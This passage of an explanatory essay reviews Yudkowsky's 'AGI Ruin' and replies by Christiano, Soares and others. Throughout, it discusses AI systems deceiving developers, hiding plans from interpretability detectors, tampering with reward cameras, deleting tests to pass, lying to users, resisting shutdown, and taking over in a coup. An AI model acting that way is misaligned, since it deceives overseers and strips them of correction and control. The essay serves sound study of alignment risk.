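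Bensinger clarified which parts of the post were jokes in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares approved before he posted it. The jokes were the title and the last answer. The title was funny because neither a high P(doom) nor a way of keeping up one's spirits is a strategy. The rest described Yudkowsky's views with no more exaggeration than usual, although "0%" was a figure of speech for a very small number.

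MIRI had not adopted a new policy either. Bensinger wrote that a plurality of its research leadership, weighted by influence on decisions, thought humanity's chances were very low, and that MIRI would act accordingly. But MIRI did not require its researchers to share that estimate or to think in terms of dignity, and they could choose their own directions without Yudkowsky's or Soares's permission. It had not given up on reducing the risk. He cited his survey from the previous year as evidence that the staff disagreed among themselves.

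### Why the post came when it did

Bensinger did not know exactly why Yudkowsky had written the post when he did, but he guessed at three causes. Yudkowsky and Soares had gradually grown gloomier over several years. They had also become less sure which concrete actions would most reduce the danger. As a result, they now put more hope in a larger community that talked candidly about the problem and produced more people who thought clearly about it.

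Yudkowsky gives a similar explanation in the post. He wrote that he had tried for a while not to alarm people, but this, like everything else he had tried, hadn't particularly worked. Now there were no plans left for a panic to disrupt. By that reasoning, he had little to lose by publishing his despair, whatever the laboratories had released that month.

Neither Bensinger nor the post mentions any AI model. Yudkowsky names DeepMind, Anthropic and Facebook's lab, but none of their results. His phrase "enormous inscrutable tensors", meaning the huge arrays of numbers inside a neural network, would have described GPT-3 in 2020 just as well. Chinchilla was the only one of that spring's models already released when the post appeared. It came from DeepMind, the company he expected to end the world, so it could have affected his mood, but nothing in the text suggests that it did.

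AI progress in general is harder to rule out. MIRI's leaders had given up on their own research partly because it was too slow for the time they thought was left, and shorter timelines would have made that problem worse. But when a reader asked whether the despair came mainly from short timelines or from the difficulty of alignment, Bensinger guessed the difficulty. He thought Yudkowsky was more confident that alignment was hard than he was about when AGI would arrive.

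The reader who had asked also argued in the comments that even fifteen years, with many more researchers, might be enough to make real progress. Within about a week he added that "the last week's worth of evidence" had persuaded him that AGI was probably five to fifteen years away, and he linked to the "fire alarm" post, which he had just written. New models had prompted his alarm, but apparently not the gloom of the post he was commenting on.

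### How readers took it

The post drew more than 500 comments and a great many upvotes. Its popularity baffled some people, one of whom wrote that seeing it so popular "makes me feel like I'm going crazy". Readers who explained their upvotes often said they wanted to reward plain speaking, and one upvoted the post despite putting the chance of success at about 30%, far above Yudkowsky's figure. The votes are therefore poor evidence that LessWrong as a whole had come to share his view.

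The best-known reply came from a user called AI_WAIFU, who wrote "Fuck. That. Noise." AI_WAIFU did not dispute the probability of doom, but said that whatever the odds, trying to die with dignity was emotionally the same as giving up and would probably push people towards "ineffective doomerism". AI_WAIFU argued that someone who wants a wonderful future will work harder for that than for a respectable defeat. Yudkowsky's first answer in the post had already called accepting death quietly ridiculous because it does nothing for the odds of survival, but this did not address AI_WAIFU's psychological point. Bensinger said he loved both the comment and the post. He saw Yudkowsky as guarding against losing touch with reality and AI_WAIFU as guarding against losing motivation, and he advised people to try both attitudes and keep the one that worked.

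Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher who worked on AI risk, proposed a different slogan in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a draw that would still let a losing player win. A good player who is far behind plans for one of those draws, however unlikely. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a better name. When he searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their lives, which he did not find inspiring. A leading alignment researcher had also told him that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure had hurt their motivation.

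Readers objected to the comparison because a Magic player knows which cards are left, while nobody knows all of humanity's outs. Someone who is sure that only one out remains might do something reckless to reach it and ruin others they had never noticed, and even a few such people could do great harm. Ladish answered that people drawn to rash schemes tend to be bad at carrying them out. He also said that he knew of no outs, and that most of the work for now was to look for them. One critic replied that in that case the advice was to learn more about the game, and that the slogan didn't help.

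Neither side had much evidence beyond its own reactions, which were mixed. One commenter said the post had brought him to tears, and another said he was going out to drink. A few months later, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that it had "almost single-handedly" caused them months of poor mental health. Others started working on the problem. One said that the post, along with a plan that seemed unworkable in a report from Christiano's research centre, had convinced him that nobody knew what to do, and he set aside four days that month to think about alignment. Another had decided that he couldn't leave the problem to the experts. All of these people chose to comment, so their accounts don't show which reaction was more common.

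### MIRI's turn to the public

MIRI's next large change of direction, in 2023, was towards supporting laws against building AGI, an idea Yudkowsky had dismissed in the comments on his own post. A reader had argued that such laws had a better than even chance of working if people tried seriously. Yudkowsky suggested that optimists first get a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, and then move on to the much harder case of AI.

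By the following year MIRI's main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. MIRI (2024) explained in its strategy update that it had lost hope of a technical solution arriving in time, while politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. The release of ChatGPT had helped change how people talked about AI. Yudkowsky's article calling for a halt was *Time* magazine's most visited page for a week. If governments would not agree to stop, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later.

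Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a note added to the update, saying that MIRI's greater advantage lay in research and that it should aim its arguments more at government scientists and laboratory leaders than at the public. But MIRI kept its new priorities, and its April newsletter, the first since July 2022, put "broad public communication and policy change" at the top (MIRI, 2024). Its leaders still thought such efforts were very unlikely to save anyone, but chose them because every other plan they knew of seemed even less likely to work.

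## The argument of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities"

On 5 June, Yudkowsky published the reasons he had left out in April. He had tried several times to write an orderly account of why AGI would kill everyone, but readers kept wanting him to answer different points first, so he gave up and published a "poorly organized list of individual rants". Most of the 43 numbered items in *AGI Ruin* form a single argument that people will get one attempt at aligning a dangerously capable AI, that this AI will have to do something enormous, and that the known ways of preparing it only work on systems too weak to matter.

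Yudkowsky takes two older ideas for granted. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant system could keep a pointless one. Instrumental convergence means that very different goals give an AI the same reasons to keep running, gather resources and remove threats. Neither idea predicts which goals a real AI will end up with. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, by a LessWrong user called lc, goes through the list item by item. In the comments, someone suggested that orthogonality looked false because the AIs people were building did not have such strange goals. Another commenter pointed out that the thesis only concerns which minds are possible, and that Yudkowsky has separate arguments about what training produces. Those arguments take up much of the list.

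### What counts as success

Yudkowsky would count any survivors at all as a success, but he predicts that current methods would not bring the chance of AGI killing everyone noticeably below 100%. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in achieving that first reduction, and that a team that managed it could probably get the risk below 5% with slightly more effort.

Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that really work. His example of such an idea is the switch from sigmoids to ReLUs in neural networks. Each artificial neuron adds up its inputs and passes the total through a fixed function. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), whose slope is never more than ¼. Engineers train a network by sending a correction signal backwards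 through its layers, and each layer multiplies the signal by the function's slope. Ignoring the network's weights, which also scale the signal, at most a millionth of it remains after ten layers of sigmoids. ReLU, which is max(0, x), has a slope of 1 for every positive input, so it doesn't shrink the signal there.

ReLU is simpler than the sigmoid, yet researchers took decades to discover how much better it works. Yudkowsky expects alignment to have similarly simple answers, but thinks people will have to make their one important attempt before finding them, using more complicated methods that work less well.

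### One attempt, with a deadline

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, surpassed human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Yudkowsky therefore sees no reason for AI to stop at the human level. He argues that a system far better than people at science and persuasion could use the internet and human helpers to develop technology that nobody could defend against, and kill everyone before they knew they were in a conflict.

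Developers can experiment on weaker systems as often as they like. But once a system can kill everyone, a mistake about its goals leaves nobody alive to learn from it. Yudkowsky calls this the "first critical try" and says that practically all the lethality comes from it. Retries greatly improve the odds of success. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, a single attempt will probably fail, but seven attempts have a 52% chance of at least one success, and 22 have a 90% chance. Real engineers do better than that because they learn from each failure.

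Yudkowsky argues that competition sets the deadline. He guesses that two years after the leading group becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. If the most powerful groups all held back, they would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. Deliberately building a weak system doesn't help either. He writes that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't prevent Facebook's laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

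### The pivotal act

The first group with an aligned AGI would therefore have to use it to stop everyone else from building a lethal one. Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal act, and his usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips companies use to train AI. He thinks every known pivotal act is too shocking for mainstream discussion, so he chose an example that he could honestly say he doesn't recommend and that takes slightly more power than necessary. He tests other people's alignment proposals by asking whether they could align a system capable of shutting down every GPU in the world. Many clever proposals fail this test immediately, because the system would be either too weak for the job or too hard to align.

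Yudkowsky says there is no weak pivotal act, meaning one that an AI could perform while still too limited to be dangerous, though such an act would be much safer. People can't stop rival AI projects today, because their rivals are about as capable as they are and don't want to stop. An AI that could stop them would have to work out something that people couldn't, and he thinks an AI that capable can't be safe merely because it is weak. He writes that having GPT-4, then unreleased, argue for science on Twitter would be "cool" but would not stop anyone.

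The weakest step in this argument is the inference that what people can't do requires superhuman insight. An AI can also be useful because it is cheap, fast and available in thousands of copies. lc suggested that limited systems could advance alignment research, show legislators the dangers and help people coordinate. None of these would stop a rival by itself, so Yudkowsky could reply that none is a pivotal act. But several alignment researchers who expected more gradual progress doubted that the world needed a single pivotal act.

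Yudkowsky also argues that developers cannot give an AI only the abilities they want it to have. He compares this goal to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. lc thought that later experience had proved him wrong, since companies were spending billions of dollars on training for particular skills, and a model trained on programming improved at it much faster than at everything else. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that this works only at the margin, and that developers who want a model far beyond the current best at one task have to improve it at nearly every task. They could not settle the question because the companies do not publish the relevant measurements.

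### From safe training to dangerous use

A chatbot can learn good behaviour by answering questions while people mark its mistakes. A system powerful enough for a pivotal act can't learn that way, because one of its mistakes could kill the people marking them. Its developers have to train it while it is weak and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to conditions it has never met, a change that machine-learning researchers call a distributional shift. Expense forces them into the same shift, since a million failed attempts at shutting down the world's GPUs would cost too much to run.

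Some problems may not appear in safe conditions. Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. If deception appears about midway through the alignment problems of superintelligence, half of those problems will appear only after AIs have begun deceiving people. Attempts to overthrow the developers would probably become an option later, because a system can't seriously consider one until it has a good chance of succeeding. Developers could stage the situation for a weak model and train away the bad response, but he expects this fix to fail once the system is much more intelligent. He also thinks AI capabilities will probably grow in a burst, causing many safeguards to fail at about the same time.

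How worrying this is depends on the size of the shift. lc pointed out that methods that worked on GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only have to get from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, fix what breaks and move on to the next model. Companies were already using AI heavily in their own research by then, and lc saw gradual improvement rather than a burst.

One commenter replied that steady gains in ability could still produce a sudden danger, and compared the risk to the ReLU function, which stays at zero and then climbs. Suppose a model needs an ability score of 100 to fool its testers. The safety methods would seem to work on models scoring 97, 98 and 99, and also on a model scoring 101 that had cheated on the tests. Gradual progress is therefore reassuring only if dangerous tendencies become visible while people can still correct them. This has happened with some tendencies. Users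 of OpenAI's o3 complained that it lied to them, and later models improved, but lies that users notice are the easiest kind to correct.

### Evolution and human goals

Even with unlimited safe training, rewarding an AI for achieving a goal would not necessarily make it pursue that goal. Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism leaves, both directly and by helping relatives. Yet hardly any humans try to maximise their fitness. They like food, sex and their own children, all of which used to go along with fitness, and once they were clever enough to invent contraception, they used it to have sex without conceiving.

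Many internal goals could lead an AI to the same good score in training. MIRI's *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, gives the example of an AI that learns to paint a barn red. The AI might have come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. Nobody could tell these preferences apart by watching it paint the barn, but they would lead to very different behaviour if it became much more intelligent.

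The page also describes an informal poll on how much people care about spreading their genes. In it, a strange being offers, for one dollar, to have a million of next year's babies born with one of the respondent's chromosomes. About 49% of more than 1,500 people refused, and at a price of $10,000 only 30% accepted. MIRI divides a million by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell and equates the offer with having 21,739 children. But a parent passes only 23 chromosomes to each child, so the offer is equivalent to having about 43,500. The respondents were Yudkowsky's Twitter followers, and MIRI advises against taking the poll too seriously, but the widespread lack of interest in sperm and egg banks also suggests that people don't care much about spreading their genes.

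A better way of scoring behaviour might not help. If developers reward an AI for what a camera shows, it can earn the reward by doing the job or by tampering with the camera. Human ratings have the same weakness, and they also contain systematic errors that a good learner will pick up. Yudkowsky says nobody knows how to train an AI to pursue things in the world instead of the signals it receives. lc disputed this at first, but decided to remove the objection after a critic explained that Yudkowsky's claim was about which goals developers could reliably choose, not which goals an AI could have. Another commenter thought developers had made some progress, because newer models were less likely to delete a program's tests to make it pass.

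The evolution analogy rests on one case, and critics have proposed others. According to *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, training a model for a task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. A breeder can look at each generation, choose which traits to keep and change course. Dogs are much friendlier to people than wolves are, so deliberate selection can influence motives. But dogs have never become more intelligent than people, so the breeding analogy can't show that their friendliness would last if they did. Yudkowsky expected objections of this kind, and answered that evolution is the only optimising process anyone has seen produce general intelligence.

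### Why abilities might spread further than good behaviour

So far the argument shows only that alignment could fail when conditions change. Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect abilities to survive the change when alignment doesn't. He argues that the world corrects mistaken beliefs but not bad goals. An engineer who is wrong about steel will see bridges fall, but one who builds sound bridges for a bad purpose gets no such correction. He also thinks that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which is how evolution could produce it, and that alignment has no such core.

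Soon afterwards, Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* gave this step its best-known name, the "sharp left turn". Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI follows instructions in English, allows certain characters to remove it from a game, doesn't strip-mine in Minecraft and answers moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes general enough to master subjects far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering. The habits of accurate thinking it learned in the games still work, but its willingness to let people shut it down disappears.

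Soares explains the difference by comparing accurate reasoning to a well that a system tends to slide into once it gets close enough. Many kinds of training push a system towards the same ways of reasoning, because accurate reasoning is useful everywhere. But the same reasoning can serve any goal, and no similar pull draws the system's goal towards what people want. Better reasoning also gives the system more ways to see that a shutdown would interfere with its plans.

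This mostly restates items 21 and 22, and Soares admits that on the central claim he is "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it". He calls it "flatly false" that he thinks alignment is extraordinarily difficult on a technical level. He compares it to other scientific fields that people have mastered, with the added difficulty that they probably have to master this one before they have worked with AGI for long. He has little hope because almost nobody is working on the hard part. MIRI's *July 2022 Newsletter* (2022) emphasised his call for far more effort on it, and in a follow-up post Soares went through current research proposals to explain why he thought the field was neglecting the problem.

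In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope argues that human abilities rose suddenly for a special reason. When people began to accumulate knowledge through culture, they tapped an unused resource that had built up on a scale of perhaps a billion to one. AI developers already use far more computing power for each new leading model than for the last, and he finds it implausible that they have a comparable untapped resource. If he's right, human history is poor evidence for a sudden jump in AI abilities, though slower progress could still take AI beyond the point at which alignment fails.

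*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) questions the idea that a more intelligent mind must discard its original motives. Its author read about evolutionary biology as a teenager and understood that his feelings for other people had evolved because they served his genes. He kept the feelings, and is happily married with a child. He also considered becoming a sperm donor to spread his genes, but never got around to it. His indifference to genetic fitness is what Yudkowsky's analogy predicts. But his other motives survived his understanding of them, so a motive doesn't have to be too complicated to understand in order to last. An AI's good motives might survive in the same way if training could instill them as firmly as evolution instilled parental love, but nobody has yet shown that it can.

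In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes tries to reconcile the claim that an AI's abilities generalise further than its alignment with the opposite claim. He attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise an AI and how much it will do by itself, and he ends up mostly pessimistic.

### An AI that accepts correction

If an AI let developers change its goal later, they would not have to get the goal right the first time. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown. Yudkowsky thinks this conflicts with goal-directed reasoning, because an AI with the goal of fetching coffee can't fetch it after being switched off. MIRI tried and failed to define an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to make them do so.

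Suppose, for example, that an agent assigns a value of 10 to delivering coffee and a value of *s* to being switched off. It does better by disabling the off switch if *s* is less than 10, and by pressing the switch itself if *s* is more than 10. If *s* is exactly 10, the agent is indifferent, so it has no reason to keep the switch working.

People can train an AI to behave as if this conflict did not exist, but Yudkowsky doubts that the behaviour would last. He compares it to training a system on arithmetic until it grasps the general rules, while also teaching it that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on familiar problems but would probably break on new ones.

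The alternative to an AI that accepts correction is one that doesn't need it because it already wants what humanity would want on reflection. Yudkowsky thinks this is even less achievable on the first try, since human values are too complicated. He warns that people make alignment look easier than it is by switching between the two plans. They answer the objection that human values are complicated by saying the AI will accept correction, and they answer doubts about correction by saying the AI will share human values.

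By 2026 there was some contrary evidence. lc observed that AI agents able to understand the case against accepting shutdown still followed new instructions mid-task without resisting. This shows that useful agents can be corrigible in practice. But one commenter thought these systems did not yet pursue goals consistently enough to test the theory, and Yudkowsky had said in the list that much of the reasoning against correction might appear only at high levels of intelligence.

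### Looking inside

If people could read an AI's plans, they might avoid a blind first attempt. Yudkowsky doubts that the available methods can reveal those plans. A graph of a language model's attention to words doesn't show whether it is planning to kill anyone. People can't rely on watching its behaviour instead, because a system that understands its situation can choose what to show. He also argues that having an AI imitate human writing wouldn't make it safe, because words record only the surface of human thought and the imitating system may work in a completely different way.

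He also warns against using a detector of bad thoughts as a training tool. Suppose 10 out of 100 candidate systems have hostile plans and a detector catches nine of them. If the developers discard those nine, the share of hostile systems falls from 10% to 1.1%. But the remaining hostile system is one the detector can't catch, and each further round of selection favours both honest systems and systems that hide their plans.

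Checking an AI's plans instead of its thoughts has a related problem. Yudkowsky argues that if people could foresee all the effects of a plan, the AI that wrote it would have to be much weaker than they are in that area, and so too weak for a pivotal act.

Yudkowsky made a more testable forecast on this subject in September 2022, when he created a prediction market that a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* later pointed to. The market was on whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would find any useful pattern inside a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. He bet the probability down to 25%. This is a much lower standard than reading a superintelligence's plans, so a success would count against his pessimism about the research without showing that the research could save anyone.

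### The people working on the problem

The last items concern the field. Yudkowsky writes that in most sciences, enthusiastic beginners underestimate a problem, fail and become cynical veterans who can warn the next generation. He cites the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on AI, who hoped that ten scientists could make a significant advance on language, abstraction and self-improvement in one summer. He argues that with AGI, the first serious failure would kill the people who might have become veterans, so he tells researchers to adopt the veterans' pessimism in advance.

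Yudkowsky thinks most AI safety researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed. He expects another billion dollars would produce mostly noise, because neither the researchers nor their funders can recognise real progress. He doesn't think paying famous geniuses from other fields $5 million each would help much. He would rather promise large rewards for good work, to be paid once it is done. He also sees no plan that holds up when he looks at it briefly, and says that a world likely to survive would have had one decades ago.

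These complaints explain why he doesn't expect a rescue, but they can't show one is impossible. They also rely heavily on his judgement of other people's work. If he is wrong about which research is promising, the field could be making progress he doesn't recognise.

### Which steps hold up the others

The steps do not form a simple chain in which every later claim depends on the one before it.

| Step | Items | What it relies on | What would undermine it |
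|---|---|---|---|
| One critical try and a deadline | 3–5 | Fatal failures and close rivals | Survivable failures or a worldwide halt |
| A pivotal act | 6–7 | The deadline | A halt, or many smaller protections |
| A leap from safe to dangerous conditions | 10–15 | The critical try and the size of the task | Small steps with early warnings |
| Training doesn't install the intended goal | 16–20 | Mainly the evolution analogy | Training that reliably shapes motives |
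| Abilities spread further than alignment | 21–22 | No strong pull towards good goals | Motives that last as well as skills do |
| Correction conflicts with goals | 23–24 | An AI that pursues goals consistently | A highly capable AI that stays corrigible |
| Inspection won't reveal enough | 25–33 | Opaque networks and possible deception | Tools that reveal plans, plus a way to change them |
| Nobody is close to a solution | 37–43 | His judgement of current research | Progress that he has missed |

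The argument depends most on the premise that alignment must succeed on the first critical try. If people could survive a failure and try again, every other difficulty on the list would become an ordinary engineering problem, though perhaps a very expensive one. The rest of the argument does not depend on the need for a pivotal act. If governments stopped all other AGI projects, no pivotal act would be needed, but anyone who later built a superintelligence would still have to align it.

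Several premises could also fail independently. Four possible ways to avoid catastrophe are a lasting worldwide halt, a weak pivotal act, training that installs the right goal, and an AI that stays corrigible. If each has an independent 10% chance of being available and any one would be enough, humanity has a 34% chance of finding at least one. To keep that figure below 1%, Yudkowsky would have to put each at about 0.25%.

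He would probably reject the assumption of independence. Good goals and corrigibility, for example, both have to persist when conditions become dangerous, so the same problem may defeat both. That is a reasonable answer for those two, but the chance of a worldwide halt depends on politics and has little to do with how neural networks generalise.

### What a model in 2022 could have shown

Very little of the argument depends on the AI of 2022. The existing systems that Yudkowsky cites are AlphaZero, from 2017, and AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3, both from 2020. He mentions AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, because critics used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve that problem. He cites GPT-3 to say that nobody knows what it is thinking. He doesn't mention Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2 or Gato, though all four had appeared before he published. He also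 gives no date for AGI. The periods of six months or two years that he discusses all start when somebody becomes able to build it.

He also says that he worked out the ideas "using the null string as input", a programmer's way of saying that nobody prompted him, and that he had been too busy with other things to write them up "for the last five years or so". This implies that he could have written much of the list in about 2017, before GPT-3 existed. This is his own recollection, but it fits what he and MIRI had published by then.

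The new models could still have made some premises more or less likely. PaLM and Gato made a long wait for AGI less plausible, which reduced the expected time for research. Gato also used one network for very different tasks, which slightly supports the idea that useful abilities arise together. Smooth improvement from one model to the next would count slightly against a sudden burst in capabilities. But none of these systems could have killed everyone, so none could show whether alignment holds at the level of capability where failure is fatal.

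Large language models answered moral questions about as well as other questions, but Soares did not consider this much evidence either way about how difficult alignment is. He pointed out that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make a more intelligent chimpanzee any more likely to give up its hunger for the sake of genetic fitness. He argued that if he and an optimist would have predicted the result with equal confidence, it shouldn't change the odds between their views.

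Soares said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he couldn't specify the thresholds. He also conceded that most of the advance evidence he expected was "evidence that we've already seen", and called this an inconvenient property of his view. It makes the view hard to test. It also gave Soares, at least, little reason to become much gloomier about alignment because of the models released that spring.

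Later models changed some people's minds, and some became less worried. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* uses the list as its starting point because Yudkowsky published it just before most researchers began to think about aligning language models. The later work's author became less worried over the following years, mainly because of how those models worked and the progress made in aligning them. He still thought researchers would very likely not finish in time.

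### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares made the case again for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Much of the reasoning is the same, but the examples are newer. According to MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 2*, the second chapter, "Grown, Not Crafted", covers the opacity of neural networks. The fourth, "You Don't Get What You Train For", returns to evolution. By then companies had trained chatbots to be friendly and helpful, and MIRI did not deny that they mostly were. It asked what mechanisms produced the friendliness and what those mechanisms would lead a superintelligence to do.

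The book's title leaves out an important condition, which Mowshowitz, in his *Book Review*, gives as building superintelligence "under anything like present conditions using anything close to current techniques". He agreed with the claim once he had added "probably" before "dies". Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible and up to date than its authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with examples that didn't quite make sense and premises that weren't fully explained.

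A reviewer in Lawfare wrote that the authors had not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last question is especially important for the 2022 argument. If weaker systems cause smaller disasters first, governments may act before the critical try, and if those systems help with alignment research, people may be better prepared for it.

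The biggest change is in the proposed solution. In the list, an aligned AI had to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. The book instead calls for an immediate halt to development, and MIRI published a draft treaty with the book's online resources. In May 2026 MIRI was still arguing that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe, and pointing to widespread calls for an international ban. The change didn't require a new theory of alignment, because Yudkowsky had already written in 2022 that a complete worldwide stop to progress in hardware and software would remove the deadline, though he treated it then as an exception hardly worth discussing.

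## What other alignment researchers accepted and rejected

Christiano answered "AGI Ruin" on 19 June, two weeks after it appeared, in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He accepted a surprising amount of the list, but his own P(doom), which he had put at about 20% in April, was far below Yudkowsky's. He had worked on the same problem for years and had seen the same models that spring, which suggests that those models alone were not enough to make doom nearly certain.

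### What Christiano conceded

Christiano accepted several claims that would alarm most people. He thought there was a good chance that powerful AI systems would deliberately and permanently take control from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup that left little opportunity to resist. He thought such systems could plausibly exist soon, and he doubted that there would be a warning everyone accepted before they became dangerous. He expected AI to make the world unrecognisable within years, or possibly months, of first having a large effect on it.

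He also shared some of Yudkowsky's low opinion of the field. He wrote that many alignment projects made no progress on the main difficulties because researchers drift towards whatever is easiest to work on. He didn't count on the rest of the world to respond sensibly either. In 2019 he had been about 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to a new challenge with very high stakes, but people's handling of the COVID pandemic had since lowered his confidence.

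His general complaint was that Yudkowsky raised good considerations but drew conclusions much stronger than his arguments supported. Four of his specific disagreements matter most because they concern the steps in Yudkowsky's argument that lead from serious danger to near-certain death.

### Learning before the critical try

Christiano agreed that developers must get alignment right the first time a failure would be fatal, but he rejected the claim that they can learn little about it beforehand. He thought researchers could build small models of alignment failures, test whether they understand what a network is doing, and work on unsolved theoretical questions. He worried that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time. He thought this made the problem far harder for institutions but had a smaller effect on the science.

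MIRI answered that the failures that matter either don't occur in weak systems or occur in a form that misleads researchers. Bensinger said that making an image classifier cautious and making an AGI safe are different problems, like building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator.

An experiment could partly test the two views against each other. Researchers would deliberately produce deception in a weak model, find a remedy, and then apply it to a series of stronger models. Christiano would expect much of what they learned to carry over, while MIRI would expect the remedy to fail once a model understood its situation well enough. But even a long run of successes would not test the step MIRI worries about most, the last one, to a model that could kill everyone.

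### Gradual progress

Christiano thought other AIs would do slightly less impressive things before any AI could win as abruptly as in Yudkowsky's stories. Developers constantly train their systems to produce impressive results, so training would weed out an AI that hid its abilities while it waited for an opportunity. He also saw no special threshold at which an AI becomes able to improve itself. He expected AI to do research much as people do and gradually get better at it.

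Christiano used "gradual" to mean that each system would be a modest improvement on the one before, so people would see much of what was coming. He thought the whole change might still take only a few years.

In July, Soares (2022) replied in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* to several people who pictured abilities and good behaviour improving together, a little with each round of training. He expected many of an AI's gains to come from outside those rounds. Much of what modern people can do is stored in their culture and textbooks, and evolution had no chance to correct them as they learned it. An AI might likewise pick up abilities faster than its developers could correct it.

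If Christiano is right, the share of AI research that AI systems do themselves should rise visibly for some time before any system can overpower people, whereas on Yudkowsky's view it could stay low until shortly before one system does nearly all of it. By 2026, companies were using AI heavily in their own research and people had not yet lost control of the world. That fits Christiano's account better, though it doesn't show that alignment will keep up with capabilities.

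### Help from AI, and the pivotal act

If AI becomes good at research before it can take over, people can use it to work on alignment. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong to say that people couldn't check such work. He wrote that in nearly every area of research and development, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it.

That is plainly true of a mathematical proof, but less clearly true of a claim such as "this model will still be honest when it is ten times as capable", which nobody can check by reading the argument for it. The two sides therefore disagree about whether AI will produce sound alignment work before it can fool the people checking it, as Christiano's hope requires.

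Christiano also thought the idea of a pivotal act was misguided. He argued that aligned AI systems could reduce the risk in many smaller ways, by advancing safety research, by demonstrating the danger convincingly, and by using up the opportunities a hostile AI would need to grow quickly. None of these has to be decisive. He worried that looking for one decisive act gave AI laboratories an unrealistic picture of what they should do.

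Soares considered a political version of this hope, in which the laboratories agree not to race, but said "that ship sailed in, like, late 2015". Like Yudkowsky, he thought that even a successful alliance would only buy time. He granted that good enough worldwide coordination would save humanity, but thought the world was nowhere near it. If a demonstration led governments or companies to hold back for years, before any disaster, Christiano's smaller steps would look much more adequate.

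### Soares on plans that avoid the problem

Soares's post, dated 12 July, mainly reviews about a dozen research proposals. He wrote most of it as imaginary conversations with the researchers and warned that he was probably misrepresenting them. He asked each of them essentially whether their plan would still work after the sharp left turn he had described in his previous post.

Soares illustrated how little anyone could do about this by describing an AI with the goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Such an AI should be easier to build than a safe one, because diamond is carbon atoms in a particular lattice and the AI wouldn't have to accept correction. Soares thought people had almost no idea how to make an AI keep even that goal once its abilities grew rapidly. He therefore saw little use in a proposal to train truthful AIs and ask them whether they were plotting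 anything. Truth is much harder to define than diamond, so the proposal assumed a solution to a harder version of the same problem.

Soares had a related objection to eliciting latent knowledge, a project associated with Christiano's research centre. The project aims to train a second system alongside an AI to report what the AI knows, including any plans to deceive. Soares imagined scientists scanning mammal brains throughout their evolution. The scientists learn to read the visual cortex and think they are doing well, but their tools stop working when one species invents language and abstract mathematics. He argued that if the reporting system kept up with the AI, it would also be a very capable mind, and researchers would have to explain why it stayed honest.

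Soares praised John Wentworth, an independent researcher, for trying to show that very different minds form similar concepts, which might let people find the right concept inside a mind unlike their own. He doubted that this would work but thought it was aimed at the real difficulty. He also wanted more work on interpreting what happens inside neural networks. He was "slightly pleasantly surprised" by how many proposals had some bearing on the problem, although most researchers were not working on those.

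He summed up his forecast as "death by problem not assailed", but wrote that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated approaches of this kind, he would start to think the odds were favourable, even if he doubted each one. Arithmetic supports this, since a hundred independent approaches with a 1% chance each would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, while five would have less than 5%.

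Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers Soares criticised, replied by email, and Soares published the exchange. Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman had been working on a test for image classifiers. The labelled training pictures show faces with words written on them, and the word always matches the expression, so the labels don't show whether to classify by expression or by word. The classifier then receives unlabelled pictures in which the two don't match, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. A good classifier should detect that both rules fit its training data and ask a person which one to use.

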